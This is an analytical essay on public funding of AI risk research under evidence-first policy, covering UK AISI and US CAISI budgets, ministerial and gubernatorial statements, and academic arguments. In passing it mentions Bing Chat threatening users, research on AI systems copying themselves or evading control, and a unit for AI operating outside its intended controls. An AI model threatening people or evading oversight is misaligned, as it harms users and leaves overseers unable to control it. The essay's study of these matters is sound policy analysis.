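# Public funding of AI risk research and the call for evidence before regulation

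## What governments have said about evidence, and what the words commit them to

Public funding of AI risk research is government spending on measuring, explaining or reducing harm from AI systems. It excludes spending on making the systems more capable or on putting them to use in places such as hospitals and tax offices. Since 2023, several governments have delayed or rejected binding rules on AI, arguing in part that too little is known about the risks. Evidence-first policy is the view that such rules should wait for, or rest on, better empirical evidence about those risks. This raises the question of whether the governments that asked for better evidence have funded the research that would supply it.

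Much of this section concerns two public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models and studies ways of making them safer, but has no regulatory power. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025.

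### How public money is promised and provided

A sum of money can mean different things in a speech, a law and a budget. In the United States, Congress funds a programme through two kinds of law. An authorisation permits the programme and names a sum for it, but provides no money. However large that sum is, the programme has nothing to spend until Congress passes an appropriation, which provides money for a fiscal year running from 1 October to 30 September.

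The British equivalent is the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once. A British figure may therefore cover three or four years, and a reader has to convert it to a yearly average before comparing it with an annual American one.

Two more terms matter for comparisons with industry. Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and chips. In-kind support is help given as computing time, model access or credits instead of cash. It can be worth a great deal to a researcher, but its stated value depends on who sets the price.

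### The British statements, 2023 to 2024

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government said it did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Its main stated reason was the cost to business, rather than ignorance of AI's dangers. It warned that "rushing to legislate too early" would risk "undue burdens". Existing regulators would apply five general principles without a statute behind them, and this would "build the evidence base" for later adjustments. That evidence was largely about whether the framework worked. For example, ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators managed without it.

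By October that had changed. On 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Prime Minister said at the Royal Society that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He gave two reasons. One was a principle, a "presumption to encourage" innovation. The other was ignorance: he asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". City A.M., in *Rishi Sunak*, reported that he repeated both reasons when asked about regulation that day.

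Sunak's next remarks matter more for the budgets. He said the government was "instead" building the capability to understand and evaluate AI models for itself, which very nearly made research an explicit substitute for a law. He cited £100 million already invested in a taskforce and announced the new institute. The state had to do this work, he said, because the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

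The UK government gave the fullest version on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. Ministers now predicted that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". They would introduce binding rules in the UK only if existing mitigations were inadequate and they had identified targeted measures that would work better. They would also need to lack confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and to judge that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Finally, they would need to be confident that a mandate would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

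Nearly all of these are questions of fact that somebody has to investigate, and the document assigned much of that work to the new AI Safety Institute. Ministers wrote that the government's "first challenge is one of knowledge" and that closing that gap "will be the task" of the institute, which would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass information between governments, companies and the public. They added that it would not certify any system as safe, because available techniques might not justify such a verdict.

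The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, credited the government with strengthening its initially light-touch approach. The institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, also noted that ministers now accepted that AI was already causing harm in everyday settings. That admission is slightly at odds with the government's claim that it knew too little. But a government can know enough to write rules about some harms while knowing very little about others, and the February text dealt mostly with the most capable general-purpose models, about which least was known.

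### Governor Newsom's veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. People often cite the veto as a pure case of evidence-first policy because of one line in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, where Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

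Newsom's main complaint in the message was about the bill's design. He objected that it singled out models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". But he would not accept a solution that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

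So missing evidence was one of Newsom's reasons for the veto, and he said it should come from the US AI Safety Institute, then less than a year old, and from risk analyses by state agencies. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was also working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on the trajectory analysis. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent while counselling caution.

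Some members of Congress had put the objection about evidence more bluntly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter to Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, who saw "little scientific evidence of harm" of the catastrophic kind the bill addressed. Unlike the governor, members of Congress vote on the federal research budget.

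### The US federal line since June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. These reasons had little to do with waiting for knowledge. The department told CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the new centre as supporting the Trump administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

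The announcement said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This phrase sounds like evidence-first policy, but it limits what the centre tests without specifying any finding that would lead the department to support a rule. The grounds for opposing rules were competition with other countries and the freedom of American firms, and no amount of research would remove either.

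The research continued after the name change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by the group (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The latest federal statements take much the same position. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current mission. The opening repeats the 2025 wording almost exactly, with "SI" in place of "AI". It describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, working through voluntary standards and voluntary agreements. The centre is still producing evidence, and a NIST notice invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift",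 the extra help a system gives a person attempting a task such as a cyberattack. Neither page makes regulation depend on what the measurements show.

The charge of inconsistency therefore applies most strongly to the British government of October 2023 to July 2024, whose ministers predicted a law, said what knowledge was missing and set up a body to find it. It applies fairly well to Lofgren and her co-signatories, and in part to Newsom. It does not apply to the Commerce Department under Lutnick, which never said it would regulate once it had the evidence. Critics may think the department's policy is mistaken, or doubt that CAISI has the means to do its job, but those are separate complaints.

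### What scholars have argued

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a short manifesto, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because a law made without a clear understanding of what it targets may do more harm than good. Fei-Fei Li, Newsom's adviser, signed it.

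Opponents of regulation like to quote that half of the proposal, but the other half is about increasing the supply of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that investment in research on risks should rise as models become more capable, and they asked policymakers to put resources into it across universities, civil society, government and industry. They wanted studies of marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also proposed an agreed blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. Without such a blueprint, a government can always ask for more research before it acts.

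In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, went further. They warned that calls for evidence had sometimes served to justify inaction, and proposed that policy should help produce evidence faster. They said governments should encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Most of this would cost taxpayers little, because it relies more on legal powers than on grants.

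Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was one of the seventeen. He and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They are sceptical of restrictions on who may build AI. They argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

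These sceptics make "reducing uncertainty" a goal of policy and ask for more funding for research on AI risks. They think too much of this research examines what models can do in a laboratory and too little examines what happens outside, where there is "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. They class the funding of risk research among the policies that will help however AI turns out.

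The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) proposes resilience as the alternative to restrictions, meaning the capacity of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand attacks and recover from them. Resilience depends on governments legislating and allocating money, and the paper calls the US federal record so far "underwhelming". It had yet to find concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which have the support of people who disagree about nearly everything else. So opponents of heavy regulation have also made the complaint about underinvestment.

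Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Krueger of the Canadian institute Mila criticize evidence-first policy more directly. They distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to impose process rules sooner, because requiring developers to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents produces the missing information.

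"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, and scores seven jurisdictions on them as of February 2025. The European Union had nine fully in place. The United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a government institute, and the United States had also proposed parts of two others. The budgets of those institutes matter more than they would elsewhere because neither country had many other official ways to gather evidence.

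Casper and colleagues also question the motives behind some calls for more evidence, which they compare with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They point out that five of the 2024 manifesto's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The 2025 follow-up does list such ties. The point about disclosure is fair, but it tells us little about whether the argument is sound, and the manifesto's request for more research money would be odd if the aim were to keep the public ignorant. Their stronger criticism is that the manifesto's four "milestones", such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that one could argue they have already been met.

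The most official account of the problem comes from a body that Sunak proposed in his Royal Society speech. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had more than a hundred contributing experts, summarises the research for governments and describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. But if acting and waiting are both dangerous because too little is known, getting knowledge faster makes both less dangerous.

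### The consistency argument

The case against a government that asks for evidence and does not pay for it can be put in five steps.

1. The government gives a lack of evidence about AI's risks as its reason for not yet making binding rules.
2. Enough of that evidence will not appear unless the government helps to produce it.
3. The government can increase the supply, at a cost that is modest beside what is at stake.
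4. Anyone who makes an action wait on a condition, and could bring that condition about at modest cost, should either work towards it or stop giving it as the reason for waiting.
5. So the government should help to supply the evidence, or stop giving its absence as a reason.

Whether a government really gave this reason depends on the speaker, as the statements above show. Even in the best case, Sunak's, there were two grounds: the presumption in favour of innovation and the missing knowledge. If the first was enough by itself, a defender could say that he owed nobody any research. I doubt his wording supports that defence, since he offered the research as what the country would get "instead", and three months later his ministers made mature understanding a condition for legislation.

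The evidence may not turn up on its own, because companies study the risks of their own models but choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

A more awkward objection is that the evidence already exists. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called Sunak's premise "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. If he is right, a government that funds more studies is putting off a decision it could already make. He is probably right about some harms. A 2025 paper by twenty authors, drawing on an earlier edition of the international report, listed scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias and violations of privacy among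 the risks already causing harm. It found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, large effects on jobs, and loss of control over AI systems. The case for funding research is strongest for this second group.

A national government can clearly increase the supply of evidence, but money cannot buy every kind. Research can measure what a model is able to do, how easily its safeguards fail, and how much it helps a novice. It cannot measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Casper and his colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. A government that insists on observed catastrophes is asking for evidence no institute can deliver, and Newsom expressly refused to require that. The British conditions concerned capabilities, mitigations and the conduct of companies, all of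 which researchers can study.

Public institutes can study AI models only if they have access to them. In 2024, UK AISI's access to unreleased models depended on the companies' pledges. Another Oxford academic, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), asked for more resources to collect and analyse data on risks, and added that regulation might be necessary if those who held data would not share it. A government that funded an institute well would meet its obligation to seek evidence only nominally if the institute could not access the models. A government might spend little and still meet that obligation by compelling disclosure. Budgets are one of several tests of good faith, but they are the main one available in Britain and at the federal level in the United States, where few disclosure rules existed by early 2025.

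The serious disagreement is over the remaining step, the moral one from setting a condition to helping to meet it. Setting a condition does not always create a duty to help meet it. A court that acquits for lack of evidence, for example, has no obligation to look for some. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a view of liberty on which those who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof, and a government that declines to restrict anyone owes no further explanation. If that is the position, the argument that governments should help produce the evidence fails.

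British ministers said that binding measures would be necessary eventually and that they would legislate when they understood enough. They did not say that they would leave AI alone unless someone proved a case against it. If a government promises to legislate once it understands the risks but does not fund the research, the public may fairly ask whether it means to legislate. The Conservatives who wrote these documents lost office in July 2024. A new government does not inherit every promise of the old one, but it inherits this one for as long as it keeps both the institute and the reason for waiting. The duty to fund research is limited, because public money is also needed for other things. The argument supports only a duty to make a reasonable effort and does not establish how much effort that is.

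### Three standards for the budgets

How much is reasonable can be judged in at least three ways, and a budget may pass on one and fail on another.

Under the most lenient standard, a government that asks for evidence must fund at least some research. Funding none is the plainest form of the inconsistency, but the standard identifies little else because a token sum is enough to pass.

A more demanding standard is whether the funding covers the cost of the tasks the government has assigned. UK AISI's 2024 tasks range from testing advanced models to basic safety research. CAISI's include guidelines, voluntary standards, evaluations of American and foreign systems, and work on security threats. This standard follows most directly from the argument because it bases the amount on what the government undertook to find out. It is also the one that can fairly be applied to CAISI, whatever the politicians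 who oversee it think of regulation. It is hard to apply in practice because official task lists are broad and nobody publishes what it costs to "understand" a model.

The most demanding standard is that public research funding should be in proportion to the size of the industry. Bommasani and his co-authors come close to it when they say that investment in understanding risks should rise with the capability of the models. The standard is appealing because more models, released faster and used by more people, give researchers more to examine. But company spending is only a rough guide to the cost of examining them. Most capital expenditure goes on buildings and chips, and doubling a laboratory's data centres does not in itself double the cost of testing its models. A small ratio of public research funding to private investment is therefore a reason to look harder at whether the research is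 keeping up, but it is not enough on its own to show that the research is falling behind.

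## The UK AI Security Institute's budget

UK AISI has a planned budget of £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, down from £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million without saying how many years this would cover. If the extra money covers the three years to March 2030, the budget will rise to about £100 million a year.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

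The £100 million that Sunak cited in his Royal Society speech was for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023 and which became the AI Safety Institute in November. It was start-up money, not an annual budget. If it lasted for the two financial years from April 2023 to March 2025, it averaged £50 million a year. That is only a guess at the rate of spending, because the department's later plans start with 2025/26.

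The two-day summit at Bletchley Park cost £27.7 million in 2023/24, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That money paid for diplomacy and should not count as research spending, whether or not any of it came from the taskforce's budget.

DSIT (2025) published the first firm annual figures in its research and development plans on 30 October 2025. The plans allocate UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years total £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute received the same sum in the June 2025 Spending Review, out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan.

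UK AISI's £240 million over four years averages £60 million a year, a cut of 9% in cash from the 2025/26 level, and inflation will deepen the cut. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% below that year's budget. According to a footnote in the plans, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations". Over the same period, DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. It raised the yearly allocation of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a funder of speculative science, from £184 million to £400 million. UK AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion for research over the four years.

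People still quote £66 million as the institute's annual budget, probably because its website lists "£66m in funding per financial year". That figure matches the plan for 2025/26 but not for any later year. The page seems out of date, since it names Adam Beaumont as interim director, but de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors at the end of November.

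These figures are all plans, and DSIT told readers to treat them as a guide because it might carry money into another year or take it from a programme that was underspending. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits central government, found that the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25. That total covers programmes far larger than UK AISI and does not show that the institute underspent. The institute is a directorate of the department and has no separate accounts, as an arm's-length body would, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of each year's allocation it used.

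### The £120 million increase

HM Treasury announced the £120 million increase in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. It describes the sum as "additional", which means it comes on top of the £240 million. The money is meant to pay for testing new AI systems, for research, and for developing technical standards. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), published by City A.M. on the afternoon of the Budget, reported that the package unveiled by the Chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million.

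The announcement gives no period for the £120 million. The table shows how this money would change the £60 million a year under several assumptions, with equal amounts in each year.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget | Change from £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120 million | £180 million | +173% |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million | +82% |
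| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million | +52% |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million | +36% |
| 2027/28 to 2031/32 | £24 million | £84 million | +27% |

The last row runs to the end of the forecast period in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). It assumes that the £60 million a year will continue after March 2030, which nobody has yet promised.

The £120 million probably covers three years, because the institute's existing allocation ends in March 2030. There is slight evidence for a shorter period. The Treasury has promised £10 million a year in its notice for work on how AI will change jobs, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists an extra £23 million for research on the economic impact of AI. If these are the same item, that funding lasts a little over two years. Spread over the same period, the £120 million would add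 about £52 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to around £112 million.

Under each of these assumptions, the institute gets more cash per year than it had in 2025/26, but only temporarily. The budget then falls back to £60 million unless ministers renew the extra funding. They will have to reconsider the figures anyway at the next spending review, due in 2027.

The totals for the package are much larger, and most of that money is not for studying AI risk. Reuters put the package at about £600 million and Koopman, counting measures announced on Budget day, at more than £700 million. UK AISI's share is therefore between a sixth and a fifth. Much of the rest goes to cyber defence, a biosecurity programme with its own AI laboratory, investment in British AI companies and a chip design academy. The part closest to the institute's work is a new National Agentic Security Unit,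 with £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. It may learn a good deal from the incidents it handles, but its money is separate from UK AISI's.

### What the budget pays for

The plans show UK AISI as a single line and don't divide it between pay, computing, contracts and grants. Staff costs are the easiest part to estimate. DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025–26, and the institute also employs people in policy, operations and strategy. If 100 technical staff cost an average of £150,000 each, including pensions and employer's taxes, they would cost £15 million a year, a quarter of the £60 million. The £150,000 is an assumption to show the scale, not a published pay figure.

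Pay matters more at the institute than in most of the civil service because it recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed the institute's work so far to its access to talent and the voluntary cooperation of companies, and wanted the government to protect both.

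Part of the budget supports work outside the institute. According to an early progress report reproduced by the trade association techUK (2024), the institute has partnerships with Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and OpenMined, which builds technical infrastructure. The institute also says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, but it does not say over what period, so that sum cannot simply be subtracted from a single year's budget.

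The cash figure leaves out in-kind support, in the form of access to public supercomputers. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through the AI Research Resource (a group of machines for British researchers) and a programme to build a larger "exascale" computer. That is 25 times the institute's annual budget, but it is roughly the price of the machines, which the institute shares with other users. It does not measure how much the institute uses them.

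If the machines last five years, they cost roughly £300 million a year, so an institute that used 5% of their time would receive computing worth about £15 million a year. If it used 20%, it would receive about £60 million, as much as its whole cash budget. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer planned as the first part of the AI Research Resource, opened in July 2025, and the Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the resource. Once the machines exist, priority access costs the Treasury nothing extra, but it makes university researchers wait.

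### What a four-year settlement allows

A research body that knows its budget until 2030 can offer jobs that run past the end of the financial year, begin a three-year study, or promise a university team money for the second year of a project before the first has finished. UK AISI competes for staff with employers who can pay far more, so being able to offer some job security is useful. The institute advertises its "long-term resourcing commitments".

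This security is only partial, because the flexibility that lets the department carry a delayed project into the next year also lets it cut programmes that underperform. The National Audit Office found that contracts the department could not cancel had already tied up 34% of its allocation for 2025/26 to 2028/29, so any savings would have to come from the remainder. The government has also been reorganising its departments. Narayan's (2026) speech as AI minister on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November, but its budget may in future appear in another department's accounts.

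A fixed budget can also go out of date. In June 2025, ministers decided to keep UK AISI at roughly its existing size for four years. Sixteen months later, they increased its four-year budget by half, which suggests they no longer thought maintaining current operations was enough.

### The government's case

Defenders of the British record can point to how early the UK founded its institute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of March 2026, Lloyd (2026), a minister in the House of Lords, called UK AISI the world's first state-backed organisation for the scientific study of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Labour kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded, gave it a four-year settlement and then raised its budget. The increase came in a tight Budget, in which the government also had to cover an average of £14 billion a year in additional debt interest.

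The institute has also done much of what ministers asked of it in February 2024. By DSIT's account, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers, and evaluators abroad use its free testing software, Inspect. The department's permanent secretary called it the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. The MPs on the business committee, who had less reason to praise the department's work, also described the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise.

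Britain easily meets the most lenient standard for a budget, which is to fund some research. It can also reasonably claim to have covered the cost of the tasks it assigned, since the institute is carrying out much of that work. The weakness is the 2025 plan, which held the budget flat in cash terms while companies kept releasing more capable models. The £120 million partly makes up for that, and over two or three years it would be a large increase by the usual standards of public spending.

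### The missing frontier AI bill

The main complaint against the government is that it paid for the evidence and then did not legislate. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share information about their tests. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* records. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim of placing requirements on those developers.

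Unlike Sunak's ministers, Labour promised a law without waiting for more research. Labour ministers later declined to give the institute legal powers, but for a different reason from Sunak's. In July 2025, Clark, a minister in the department, answered a question about such powers by saying that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This argument is about who should regulate, and more evidence would not obviously change it. By saying "most", Clark also left open what should happen to the few powerful models that the manifesto was about.

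The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills. None was a standalone AI bill, which Jones (2026) called notable in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The closest bill that Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products, including AI. The government could still introduce an AI bill before the next session, because it can introduce bills that the King's Speech did not mention.

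Pressure for a law grew in the autumn after security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), published by openDemocracy on 8 October, reported that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI in mid-November, as the business committee's report confirmed.

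The missing bill also limits how much evidence the budget can buy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will get access to a model before release or be told about an incident. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute disagrees with it about a model's safety. The committee wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. Both measures would give the institute information that it cannot currently buy, whatever its budget.

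Defenders can reply that the research is useful without a statute, because companies can act on the institute's test results and other parts of government can use them to prepare for attacks. Companies may also cooperate less if they come to see the institute as an arm of a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote in October that the institute was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The committee proposes giving legal powers to the state while keeping UK AISI a research body, and it is hard to see why that should ruin its relationship with companies.

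A late bill does not show that the research was underfunded. Britain may have met its obligation to seek evidence and still have broken a promise to legislate. But a government that has paid for three years of testing and received the results finds it harder each year to say that it does not know enough. The October announcement can also be read less charitably, as the government again offering more research money while delaying the rules.

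### The change of name

Kyle announced the institute's current name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT's *Performance report* also linked the name to national security.

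SC Magazine UK, a cybersecurity publication, considered the change significant. It noted that the government had founded the institute to advance the world's knowledge of AI safety, find out what each new model could do, and carry out fundamental research on keeping people safe. Kyle's examples all concern people who use AI to do harm, not systems that discriminate against job applicants or act against their operators' wishes. If the institute stopped studying such systems, the same budget would pay for answers to fewer of the questions that ministers had raised in 2024.

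The record since then is reassuring about the institute's work on AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. In October 2025, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025) listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and crime. The institute itself lists research on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how to control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI could influence people's views. In July 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025) still described the remit broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

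The objection is stronger for everyday harms such as bias, which are not on any of these lists. The government can fairly reply that good evidence on bias already exists, and that an institute with £60 million a year has reason to spend it where the least is known. But if the evidence on everyday harms is good enough to stop paying for more, the government should not delay rules about them for lack of evidence.

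## The US institute's budget, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each fiscal year since 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. UK AISI's planned £60 million a year is about eight times as much, at $1.33 to the pound. The Trump administration proposed raising CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027 in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, but Congress has not yet passed the appropriation.

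CAISI is funded by a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies open when Congress has not finished the regular appropriations. The current one dates from 2 September 2026 and holds agencies at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to the Peterson Foundation's *What Is a Continuing Resolution*. At $10 million a year, CAISI gets about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to that date. The $10 million for 2026 was a maximum, according to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

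| Fiscal year | Stage | Sum for CAISI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Provided | $10 million | FedScoop |
| 2025 | Provided | $10 million | FedScoop |
| 2026 | Provided | Up to $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| 2027 | Requested | $27 million | NIST |
| 2027 | Provided so far | 2026 rate until 11 December | Peterson Foundation |

### How the budget stayed at $10 million

US AISI was months old when it received its first $10 million, and the Biden administration asked for more for 2025. But Congress funded NIST that year through a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular appropriation. Such a resolution mostly repeats the previous year's sums, and the institute kept its start-up budget for a second year. NIST's research account also received $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration to modernise its computer systems, but the budget documents do not connect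 that money with the institute.

House and Senate negotiators published their agreement for fiscal year 2026 on 5 January 2026, three months into that fiscal year. It required NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore have complied by spending $55 million on AI and giving CAISI only $2 million of it, but it could not have given CAISI $20 million. Agencies covered by the agreement also need permission to move money between activities, as Federal Budget IQ notes, so NIST could not easily top up CAISI from another programme.

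The other $45 million or so complicates the comparison with Britain. Some of it supports AI risk research outside CAISI, and NIST has long published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. But NIST describes its AI work as covering performance, reliability and security, and does not separate out the study of risks. NIST therefore spends more than $10 million on AI risk research, but less than $55 million.

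NIST also committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million that Congress provided for AI across the agency in 2025. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. Unfilled jobs probably explain part of the delay, since the AI programme had 81 posts in 2025 but only 67 full-time staff-years of work. NIST does not give CAISI's share of the uncommitted money, but the figures suggest that a larger appropriation would not have led to more research immediately.

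NIST has given two figures for CAISI's 2027 budget request. Its slides dated 16 June 2026 give $28.0 million (NIST, 2026), while its formal submission to Congress gives $27 million. Both put current funding at $11 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, NIST's AI programme would grow by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is for CAISI and $0.947 million is for rising pay and prices. The slides seem to credit all $17.0 million to CAISI.

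The submission does not explain why it starts from $11 million when Congress had set a maximum of $10 million. The $11 million may already include the adjustment for pay and prices, because $10 million, $0.947 million and $16.053 million add up to exactly $27 million. In that case the slides count the adjustment twice. Alternatively, NIST may have given CAISI slightly more than the agreement appears to allow. NIST lists $56 million for AI in 2026, also $1 million above Congress's figure.

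### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration's proposed $27 million would be nearly three times the 2026 maximum. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

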